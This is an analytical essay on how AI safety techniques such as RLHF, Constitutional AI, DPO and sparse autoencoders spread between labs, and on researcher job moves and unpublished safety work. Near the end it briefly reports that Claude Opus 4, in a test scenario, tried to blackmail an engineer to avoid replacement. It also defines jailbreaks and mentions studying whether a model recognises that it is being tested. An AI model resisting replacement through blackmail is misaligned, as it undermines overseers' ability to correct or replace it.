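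Many of the Llama 2 researchers at first preferred to train the model on answers written by people, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for being unstable. But they write that reinforcement learning proved highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". It sounds as if results persuaded them more than personal contacts did, although a paper would be unlikely to mention such contacts.

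RLHF is still standard. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call it a default ingredient in many language models because it is easy to add to other training and its cost is moderate. Reports on individual models are less specific. In its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions data from human trainers and says it uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes some of that model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. But people, other models and automatic tests can all do the grading, so it is unclear how much of the 2017 method remains in use.

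### Constitutional AI

RLHF usually takes tens of thousands of human judgments, and judging harmful answers is unpleasant work. In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgments about harm with around ten written principles, which they called a constitution. The method works as follows:

1. Give a harmful request to a model trained only to be helpful. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it will probably explain how.
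2. Ask the model to criticise its answer according to one of the principles, and then to rewrite it. Repeat this with other principles.
3. Train a model on the rewritten answers.
4. Have that model write two answers to each of many harmful prompts, and ask an AI model which answer fits a principle better.
5. Train a reward model on these AI judgments, plus human judgments about helpfulness, and use it as in RLHF.

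The resulting model was less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human judgments. It was also less evasive, explaining its objections to a request instead of just refusing to talk. Anthropic could change the model's aims by editing a few sentences instead of hiring people to relabel everything.

All 51 Constitutional AI authors were at Anthropic, but other labs also used written rules for chatbots. Three months earlier, Glaese and colleagues had trained Sparrow on 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, with people judging whether it had broken them. LaMDA's developers had also asked raters about individual rules. Irving, from the Sparrow team, had written the 2019 paper with Amodei and Brown, from the Constitutional AI team, so the two teams had a direct co-authorship tie and the idea could have passed in either direction. However, three months is very little time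 for a team of 51 to read about Sparrow, run its own experiments and write them up, so the two teams were more likely working in parallel.

Google followed Anthropic's paper nine months later with *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which cites both of Anthropic's 2022 papers. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Bai and colleagues' name for the last two steps of their method. Dung and Mai credit the Google work with showing that AI feedback works even if the model giving it and the model receiving it started out the same. This can save a lab money, because it does not always need a stronger model as the judge.

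Some people had worked at both Google and Anthropic. Brown, for example, co-wrote *Constitutional AI* and had been at Google Brain. But there is no sign that he or any other former colleague contributed to Google's paper, and Anthropic had put its principles and many of its prompts online, which would have been enough for a careful reader to start using the technique.

Labs sometimes adopted a safety technique without its safety purpose. In October 2023, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, released the chatbot Zephyr. It learned from a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored other models' answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) state in *Zephyr* that they did not consider whether the model produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice. They had adopted AI feedback, which saves money, without the part meant to prevent harm. Whether Zephyr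 counts as an adopter of Constitutional AI depends on whether one defines that technique by its use of AI feedback or by its aim of preventing harm.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, is closer to the original purpose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) name it alongside RLHF and Constitutional AI as one of the main methods alignment researchers have focused on. AI developers also use lists of written criteria to reward good work on tasks with no single correct answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026) is one example, and it cites both the 2017 RLHF paper and Google's paper on AI feedback.

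Claude still has a constitution. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise the constitution's rule that Claude must obey certain hard constraints even if it considers them unethical. The constitution is clearly still important at Anthropic, although the training built around it may have changed a good deal since 2022.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same job as RLHF without a separate reward model and without trial and error. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as Ziegler and colleagues, which was a high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. For any reward *r*, the model that best meets this goal gives each answer the probability

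$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, it takes the original model's probability and raises it for answers with a high reward. *Z(x)* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Z(x)* is a sum over every possible answer, so it is very expensive to calculate. Fortunately, the RLHF formula for people's choices depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt and have the same *Z(x)*, which therefore cancels. The model can then learn directly from pairs of answers by minimising

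$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer people preferred, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one they rejected, and *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The ratio between them has grown fourfold, which the formula takes to imply that people would pick the preferred answer about 53% of the time. If the ratio had grown a millionfold, which is possible for a long answer, the figure would be 80%. Training keeps increasing the ratio, but makes smaller updates for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

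This replaces a complicated and often unstable process with something more like ordinary training on a fixed set of examples. All six authors were at Stanford when they published in May 2023.

The first well-documented use of DPO elsewhere was Zephyr, five months after the DPO paper. Tunstall and colleagues, who developed Zephyr, thank the DPO paper's three lead authors for their insights, so the two teams had been in contact. A co-authorship network built from these two papers would show no tie between the teams.

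Zephyr may have helped draw attention to DPO in Europe. Hugging Face built it on a model from Mistral, a French company that former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded in April 2023, according to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025). On a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, while Mistral's chatbot, built on the same model, scored 6.84. Two months later Mistral had a new chatbot trained with DPO, and *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes this chatbot as the best open model of December 2023. Mistral's engineers may have noticed an outside team doing better with their model, though they may also have been testing DPO already.

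Chinese developers adopted DPO almost as quickly. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, described using it in its *DeepSeek LLM* paper in January 2024, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen2 models later that year.

Meta is headquartered in Menlo Park, next to Stanford, but its first detailed account of using DPO came in July 2024, 14 months after the original paper. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better, especially at following instructions.

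Companies in Paris and Hangzhou adopted DPO faster than nearby Meta, which is some evidence against the idea that proximity helps. But many of Meta's language-model researchers worked in other cities. Meta also released Llama 2 only two months after the DPO paper, too soon to rebuild its training around a new method, and its next major release came the following spring. The delay before a lab's first documented use of a technique depends partly on how often that lab releases models.

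DPO remains in use, although not always in its original form. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral had the model write two new answers to each prompt during training and used a reward model to rank them. This brought back much of what DPO had removed, but Mistral found that it worked significantly better than training on a fixed dataset. Tice and colleagues followed a published DPO recipe from Olmo 3, another open model. DPO is a general training tool, and only 26,000 of their 270,000 pairs of answers were about safety.

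*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) lists RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI among the main current approaches to alignment. It has co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a 2026 map of the field's co-authors would link all three labs. But that link formed years after the techniques had spread.

### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and Korean text, so it is difficult to tell what the model is representing by looking at its neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-describes the activity as a combination of features, each of which ideally has a single meaning. It has far more features to choose from than there are neurons, but it may use only a few at a time. Training minimises

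$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where *x* is the original activity, *x̂* is the version rebuilt from the features, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly feature *i* is active. The first part penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

Two groups applied sparse autoencoders to language models at almost the same time. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early results in December 2022 while at Conjecture, a company in London. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, including Sharkey, followed with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. This loose group had links to the volunteer collective EleutherAI, the MATS mentoring programme and Apollo Research. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much larger study,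 a few weeks later.

The gap is too short for Anthropic to have copied the September paper. Both groups drew on a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers and others. *Toy Models of Superposition* explained why neurons have mixed meanings and discussed this kind of solution. The general method, finding a few components that together explain a signal, had been familiar in neuroscience since the 1990s. The two groups could therefore have arrived at the same technique without either learning it from the other.

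The route to Google DeepMind is clearer. Neel Nanda had been at Anthropic and co-wrote its April 2022 RLHF paper. By 2023 he was leading an interpretability team at DeepMind, and he posted an open replication of Anthropic's study the month it appeared. His team published an improved sparse autoencoder in April 2024. One co-author was Arthur Conmy, whom Joseph Miller had been able to question in person at LISA's shared office.

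In June 2024, OpenAI published its own version, with code, and applied it to GPT-4. Gabriel Goh and Alec Radford, who co-wrote the paper, had previously written one about the neurons of an image model with Chris Olah, who went on to lead Anthropic's interpretability research. So DeepMind and OpenAI both had direct ties to Anthropic. DeepMind's London team published two months before OpenAI's, although OpenAI was in the same city as Anthropic.

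In March 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and announced that it would make them a lower priority. Dung and Mai cite Nanda's 2025 argument that interpretability works best as one layer of protection among several. They also write that sparse autoencoders are still hard to scale and evaluate.

Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders. In its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it used them to study whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Nanda's ties to Anthropic may have helped DeepMind try the technique early, but his team still turned away from it after disappointing results. A study that recorded only the date of first use would miss this later difference between the labs.

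### The four compared

The table treats each lab's adoption as a separate case. The delay starts at the 2019 paper on language models for RLHF and at Anthropic's October 2023 study for sparse autoencoders. A co-author or former-colleague tie counts only if it connects an inventor to someone on the adopting team. "None evident" means that the papers show no tie, although one could exist. The cities are those of the labs or teams mainly responsible.

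| Technique and adopter | Delay in months | Co-author tie | Former colleague | Same city | Open code or data | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, DeepMind | 30 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Moderate |
| RLHF, Anthropic | 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| RLHF, Meta | 46 | None evident | None evident | No | Yes | Moderate |
| Constitutional AI, Google | 9 | None evident | None evident | No | Principles and prompts | Yes |
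| DPO, Hugging Face | 5 | None evident | None evident | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, Mistral | 7 | None evident | None evident | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, DeepSeek | 8 | None evident | None evident | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, Meta | 14 | None evident | None evident | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind | 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Sparse autoencoders, OpenAI | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

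Only comparisons within a technique mean very much, because adoption time depends so heavily on when the technique was invented. RLHF appeared when language models were too small to benefit much from it, while DPO appeared just after ChatGPT had made every AI company want a chatbot. The four cases with a co-author tie took an average of about 19 months and the six without one took about 15, but it is almost certainly misleading to conclude from this that ties slowed adoption.

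Those comparisons give more support to ties. The labs that had members of the original RLHF team were more than a year ahead of Meta with the technique, and both labs that quickly adopted sparse autoencoders had close ties to Anthropic. The evidence for place is weaker. For each technique, one adopter with ties was in the inventors' city and the other was in London, and the London lab published slightly earlier both times. A difference of a month or two is too small to show that distance helps, but it suggests that being in San Francisco gave no great advantage to labs that already had ties.

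DPO fits neither explanation well. It spread from California to New York, Paris and Hangzhou in eight months with hardly any visible ties between the labs. The formula fits on one line and the training code was free, so there was little for a personal contact to explain.

### Were the techniques just cheap and useful?

Labs may simply adopt whatever saves money or makes a better product. Dung and Mai use "safety tax" to mean what developers give up to make a system safe, which often includes performance. The higher the tax, they point out, the more reason developers have to skip safety measures. For large models, RLHF had almost no tax. Anthropic's researchers argued that there was little reason to release a model without RLHF, since the training made models easier to use.

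The other two training methods were also good for business. Constitutional AI replaced a large amount of paid labour with a page of text, and DPO saved computing power, so even a company that cared nothing about safety would have had a reason to adopt either one. Zephyr's developers used both AI feedback and DPO while leaving safety for later.

This is a better explanation of which techniques spread than of who adopted them first. A method that needs little computing power at Hugging Face also needs little at Meta, yet their delays differed by nine months. Some of the difference could come from need, since a small company gains more from a method that runs on 16 processors. The rest must come from other factors, such as release schedules, ties or luck.

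Cost and usefulness also don't explain why sparse autoencoders spread. They are expensive to train for a large model, and they didn't make chatbots more pleasant to talk to. Three frontier labs worked on them anyway, and researchers at all three had written papers with one another. Perhaps ties matter most for techniques whose benefits aren't obvious, much as they did for little-known papers in mathematics. A simpler possibility is that only labs with an interpretability team had any use for the technique, and the people who run such teams all know one another.

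If this pattern is real, it is not very encouraging for safety, because the techniques that most need help to spread are the ones that cost money and give a lab no commercial benefit. We can learn little about how those techniques spread from RLHF, Constitutional AI and DPO. The only one of the four that fits this description lost much of its support at DeepMind within a year of the team's first paper.

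### What four famous successes can't show

These four techniques are well known because they spread. Suppose, generously, that three of them had a helpful tie between the inventors and an early adopter, and that they were the only four to spread from a pool of 100. If 75 of the 100 had such a tie, then 3 of the 75 techniques with ties spread and so did 1 of the 25 without, which is 4% either way, so the ties made no difference. But if only 25 of the 100 had a tie, the rates were 12% and 1.3%, and a tie made a technique nine times as likely to spread. The four histories are identical in both cases, so we can't tell which is right without knowing how many of the other 96 techniques had ties.

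Ties are probably also common in cases where a technique didn't spread, since a researcher at one frontier lab will often have a former colleague at another. Someone who looks hard enough for a tie between two labs will probably find one, whether or not anything passed along it. LaMDA is a useful counterexample because Google had every opportunity to use RLHF in 2022 and didn't, but one counterexample isn't enough to estimate how often ties lead to adoption.

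Fame could also bias the comparison the other way. If ties matter most for techniques from little-known teams, the famous cases make ties look less important than they are for most safety research.

The four cases aren't independent. DPO solves the same mathematical problem as RLHF, and the second half of Constitutional AI is RLHF with harmlessness judged by an AI instead of by people. Amodei and Brown helped write the founding papers of two of the techniques, and Olah co-wrote *Constitutional AI* and helped lead the work on sparse autoencoders. If this small group was unusually good at choosing problems, or unusually generous with data, that would affect several rows of the table.

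The dates are uncertain too, because they come from publications. A lab may have used DPO for months before it said so, or used Constitutional AI without ever mentioning it.

A fairer sample would start with techniques that may or may not spread, and the one in *Alignment Pretraining* would be a good candidate. Tice and colleagues added made-up documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's early training data, where they formed about 1% of the text. On one set of test questions, the share of answers in which the model chose to misbehave fell from 45% to 9%, while its average score on general ability tests dropped by at most four percentage points. The work comes from Geodesic Research, a small organisation, with co-authors at Cambridge, Oxford and UK AISI. The technique is fairly cheap but doesn't obviously improve a product, so its inventors' contacts may matter more to its spread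 than they did for DPO.

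## What do researchers carry when they change employers?

Tom Brown and Dario Amodei had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI before they started at Anthropic, so they did not have to learn it from a paper. Researchers who change jobs take what they remember with them, including failed experiments that nobody wrote up. They also stay in touch with some old colleagues, so knowledge can later travel back to their former employer. Economists have measured both effects with patents and have recently begun to follow AI researchers from job to job.

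### Job-hopping in Silicon Valley

Knowledge may stay near its source partly because the people who have it change employers without moving house. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) examined citations to important semiconductor patents, using controls from the same technology class much as Jaffe and colleagues had done. It found that citations were localized only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley.

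They then used patent records to reconstruct inventors' careers. An inventor who patented for one firm and later for another had presumably changed jobs. As Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012) explain in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, patents had more local citations in regions where inventors often moved between nearby firms, and fewer where they often moved to or from other regions.

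Workers in Silicon Valley changed employers often. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) quotes AnnaLee Saxenian's history of the region, which reports that average annual staff turnover at local electronics firms exceeded 35% in the 1970s and reached 59% in small firms.

Comparing regions can't prove that job moves caused the localization, because a region with many chip firms has both more jobs to move between and more neighbours to learn from. But Breschi and Lissoni's Italian inventors, who changed employers far more often than cities, also fit the job-move explanation. If it is right, an AI lab that opens an office near a rival benefits mainly because the two can hire each other's staff, and much less because their staff can meet socially.

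### What the new employer gains

A company may hire an inventor because it already uses the inventor's work, so if it cites that work heavily after the move, the move may not be the cause. Singh and Agrawal found that hiring firms cited their future recruits' patents more than similar patents even before the recruits arrived.

They therefore measured the change in citations instead of the level:

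$$\text{effect} = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

*F* is how often the hiring firm cites the recruit's earlier patents, and *C* is how often it cites control patents from the same class and year. Suppose a firm's citations to a recruit's patents rise from two a year to six after the move, while its citations to the controls rise from one to two. Comparing only the years after the move gives an effect of four citations a year. The formula gives three, because it subtracts the one-citation gap that existed before the move.

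On average, hiring an inventor increased the firm's use of that inventor's earlier patents by about 202%, but from a very low base. The firm's citations to each earlier patent rose from 0.0140 a year to 0.0396, so a recruit with ten patents would bring roughly one extra citation every four years.

Almost half of the increase in citations came from recruits citing their own earlier patents. Inventors at the new firm who had not worked with the recruit accounted for only a third. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues picked up the ideas, but it stayed high for years. A lab that hires an expert in a safety technique may therefore be able to use the technique for as long as the expert stays, without many other people there learning it. Citations may understate how much colleagues learn, though, because someone who learns from the recruit how to fix a crashing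 training run has no reason to cite a patent.

The method also can't rule out that a firm hires people just as it enters a new field. A company that decides to work on interpretability will hire interpretability researchers and start citing interpretability papers, and it might have cited the same papers without the new staff. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that only something like random job moves would rule this out.

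### What flows back to the old one

Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, asked whether people in an inventor's old location used the work the inventor did after moving away. They took American patent applications from 1989 and 1990 by inventors who had previously patented somewhere else. People in the old location cited these new patents about 50% more than expected if the inventor had never lived there, which would not happen if only current neighbours mattered.

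Much of this premium came from the institution where the inventor had worked. Agrawal et al. attribute it to lasting friendships between former colleagues rather than to companies' systems for sharing knowledge. The effect was nearly twice as large between fields as within them, and Head et al. later found a similar pattern in mathematicians' ties.

Agrawal and colleagues identified movers by matching names within a patent class, so they may sometimes have mistaken two people with the same name for one person who moved. Such errors should make the estimate too low, because the second person has no old friends in the supposed former location.

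Companies can also benefit from losing staff. Rosenkopf and Corredoira (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that when a company hired someone away from a semiconductor firm, that firm became more likely to cite the company's patents. They point out that if employees carried only skills, the old employer would lose out. A gain for the old employer suggests that colleagues keep talking after one of them leaves. The effect was stronger when the two firms were far apart, presumably because neighbouring firms have other ways to learn about each other's work.

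Azoulay and colleagues tracked 9,483 elite American life scientists, of whom 2,894 moved between academic institutions at least fifty miles apart. They compared citations to work the movers finished before moving with citations to similar work by scientists who stayed. Papers from the old location cited the movers' articles almost as often as before. But patents from the old location cited the movers' articles less often, and the drop was larger for citations to the movers' patents. Papers from the new location cited the movers' articles much more.

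This is compatible with the 50% premium because the two studies used different baselines. An old employer can cite a departed inventor less than it would have if the inventor had stayed, but more than if the inventor had never worked there.

The difference between papers and patents suggests that academics can follow a departed colleague's research from a distance, while people who turn research into products rely more on having the scientist nearby. Putting a safety filter into a released model is closer to product development. If the filter's inventor leaves, the remaining staff may keep up with the inventor's papers and still find it harder to make the next version work. However, Azoulay and colleagues excluded scientists who took jobs in industry, so their results don't cover the most common kind of move in AI.

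### From universities to AI companies

By 2019, 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) derives these figures by linking the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to Census Bureau employment records. In 2021, the best-paid 1% in industry earned about $1.9 million, compared with $392,000 for their counterparts in universities.

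They also compared academics who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university, since both groups were willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry were writing 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group and obtaining 530% more patents.

The change behind the second figure is smaller than it sounds, because academics rarely patent anything. The chance that a researcher obtained any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by 30. Akcigit and colleagues interpret this as a move from open science to proprietary research, which may weaken spillovers. But patents publicly describe how inventions work, so others can still read some of the knowledge even if they can't freely use it.

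The move to industry often begins with a paper. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, which made it possible to compare authors whose papers had similar ratings but different outcomes. Luck strongly influences such decisions. When NeurIPS had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

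Accepted authors still differed from rejected ones on average, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave each rejected author a weight of

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the estimated chance that the author's paper would have been accepted. A rejected author with a 75% chance counts three times, while one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. The weighted group then resembles the accepted authors in its paper ratings, careers and backgrounds.

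Having a paper accepted made authors about three percentage points more likely to have moved to a top technology company after one year, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely after two or three. For students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points in the third year. The top companies were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so the results may not hold for OpenAI or Anthropic.

If companies find recruits through their papers, the recruits' best-known ideas are public before they arrive. A technique that seems to have reached a lab with a new employee might have reached it anyway, and the lab might have hired the employee because it was already interested in the technique. But the employee also knows things that the lab could not have learned from the papers.

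Meeting in person at a conference also seems to lead to some jobs. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper were about one percentage point more likely to join one of the conference's smaller corporate sponsors within a year, but no more likely to join companies that sponsored it only in the year before or after. These jobs can create ties that last much longer than the conference.

#### Which employers pass on the most?

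Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to ask which employers' former staff bring the most useful knowledge. For each of about 3,500 American public companies, they calculated how much AI experience its recruits came from:

$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i p_i \, \frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from employer *i*, *A<sub>i</sub>* is the number of AI staff at that employer, and *L<sub>i</sub>* is its total staff. If half of a company's recruits came from a start-up where 40% of staff worked on AI, and half from a bank where 2% did, the company's AI pool would be 0.21.

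Companies with a larger pool had higher sales for a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The gains seemed to come from employers that ran many experiments and had flat hierarchies. Wang and colleagues argue that staff at such places learn to do a bit of everything. When the researchers tested both traits together, only flat hierarchies still had a statistically significant effect.

Wang and colleagues' measure of flatness is questionable, however. They divided an employer's total staff by its number of management levels, which could not exceed 12. A start-up with 120 people and six levels scores 20, while a corporation with 120,000 people and 12 levels scores 10,000. The employers this study counts as flat may therefore mostly be large ones. That would weaken the contrast they draw with older information technology, for which earlier studies found that most spillovers came from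 big companies. Higher sales are also weak evidence that the recruits made anyone's models safer.

### Moves between frontier labs

Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI colleagues, including Brown and Chris Olah. A group like this can carry more knowledge than the individual recruits in Singh and Agrawal's data, because its members already know how to work together and each remembers different parts of a method.

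Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 RLHF paper at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. A map of the field based only on his latest affiliation would leave out his links to DeepMind and OpenAI.

The best-known moves of 2026 mostly involved researchers outside safety. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left it for Anthropic. It says frontier AI companies are tightly connected and hire from the same small pool. Lilian Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. But her new job was to work on AI systems that help improve their successors, so it is unclear whether her knowledge of safety will shape her work there.

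Safety staff have often left the frontier labs altogether, or left for destinations that news reports don't name. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had both led safety-related teams. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president as Heidecke left. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that some other former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic.

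MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as irresponsible development. Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) two weeks after leaving, and announced in it that he would join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. An evaluator that works with several labs could spread good testing practice among them, as long as its staff keep each lab's secrets.

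Joe Carlsmith moved in the other direction, leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and constitution, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Co-authorship ties between labs would not show a move like his or Benton's.

These reports show that people who know about safety techniques often change jobs, but none traces a particular technique from one employer to the next. Moves may also do harm. Axios points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues left behind. If a demanding safety technique depends on one enthusiast, the old lab may drop it after that person leaves, even if the new lab adopts it.

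### What the law lets a mover take

In much of the world, employers can use non-compete clauses to stop departing staff from joining a rival for some time. California has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since 1872, with few exceptions, and since 2024 its law has also declared them void even if signed in another state. An Anthropic researcher in San Francisco can therefore move to OpenAI without a waiting period.

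Wang and colleagues cite research by Fallick and others which found that California's ban on non-competes substantially increased job moves in information technology and helped create Silicon Valley. The size of the effect is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that executives with a non-compete have about a 1.8% lower chance of leaving each year than others, a very small difference compared with the 35% turnover of the 1970s. Executives may respond differently from engineers, but the large number of nearby employers probably mattered as well as the law.

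Courts in Britain do enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than is reasonable, often between three months and a year. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes to keep some of its British staff from working for a rival for up to 12 months, and paying them during that time. A researcher under a 12-month non-compete who resigned when the DPO paper came out could have been kept from joining a rival throughout the method's early spread.

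Labs that are equally close together may therefore exchange knowledge at different speeds in London and San Francisco. If place matters mainly because researchers change jobs, techniques should pass between neighbouring labs more slowly in King's Cross than in San Francisco. The speeds should differ little if casual conversation is the main reason.

Trade-secret law applies in both places. It protects information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Nobody can claim a published technique as a secret, and employees are free to use their general skill and experience. A researcher who changes labs may therefore build a filter from their old lab's paper, but may not bring the lab's code with them.

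The details that a paper leaves out are harder to classify. American law can protect even knowledge of what doesn't work, if finding it out was expensive. A researcher who says "Don't bother, we tried that for three months" could save a new employer a lot of time and, in some cases, reveal a trade secret. Singh and Agrawal quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that legal rights could only partly stop information from spreading through job moves, because it is so hard to distinguish one piece of information from another.

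The risk of being sued is real. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of prospective hires. If so, the information reached OpenAI before they could have started work there. A lab might be happy for a rival to copy a safety method, but a new employee can't be sure of that, so the safest course is to say nothing about the old job.

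### Movers who vanish from the data

A citation study can detect what a researcher who changes employers passes on only if somebody publishes. The patent studies miss even the move itself unless the inventor patents again at the new firm. Akcigit and colleagues note the same problem with AI researchers, who disappear from publication data "precisely when their trajectories become most interesting".

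Suppose 100 researchers leave one university for another, and 100 leave for companies. All 200 use a technique from their old lab in their new jobs, and each paper they write has a 20% chance of citing it. If the academics write two papers a year each, they produce about 40 citations a year. If the company researchers write 65% fewer papers, they produce about 14. Judging by citations, the academics would appear to have carried almost three times as much knowledge, although both groups carried the same amount.

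Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall in publishing. Five years after joining a top company, researchers published 57% fewer papers, and 46% fewer AI papers, than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. Some of the drop may be a return to normal, because the people who joined companies had been publishing increasingly often before they moved. They also became relatively more likely to write highly cited AI papers, so the most influential work may be less likely to disappear than the rest.

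Employment records show where researchers work even if they never publish again, but not what they do there. Akcigit and colleagues tracked people through payroll data, and Miserocchi and colleagues used online professional profiles.

Like other unrecorded ties between labs, these missing moves can make a safety technique seem to have spread through proximity. If an engineer leaves Anthropic for OpenAI, rebuilds a safety filter there and never publishes another paper, a study based on author lists would still place the engineer at Anthropic. It would show only that two labs in San Francisco use the same technique.

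## What passes between labs without leaving a citation?

Researchers who move to companies publish much less than those who stay at universities, partly because companies don't want to make everything public. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company leaves much of its safety work unpublished. Techniques can still spread without anyone citing a paper. Rivals may hear about the work from a friend, download code that came out of it, or receive a private briefing, and a government can require several labs to adopt the same practice at once.

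### Why labs hold safety research back

The most defensible reason for leaving safety work unpublished is that attackers could use it. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If a lab publishes a filter along with the jailbreaks that still get past it, other labs can improve the filter, but anyone can use the jailbreaks. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because the next generation of models may train on it and learn what the expected answers look like.

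Some safety research is also worth money. RLHF began as safety research and ended up making chatbots good enough to sell, so a lab that discovers something similar today has a strong reason to keep it secret. Similarly, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

Publishing a safeguard can also pressure a lab into paying to use it. Suppose a lab finds that having a second model check every answer prevents most dangerous ones but raises running costs by 30%. If the lab publishes this, regulators and journalists can ask why its own products lack the check, which they wouldn't otherwise know to ask.

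The risk of embarrassment also gives labs a reason not to publish. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Many news stories treated this as a fault of Claude's, although Anthropic soon found the same behaviour in other companies' models. A lab that had seen it and kept quiet would have avoided the bad press. A former policy researcher at OpenAI has said that papers describing a problem were much harder to publish if they offered no solution, which fits what another former employee told Transformer about the company's reviews.

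Not every unpublished result has a motive behind it, though. Writing a paper takes weeks, and many findings are too small to deserve one.

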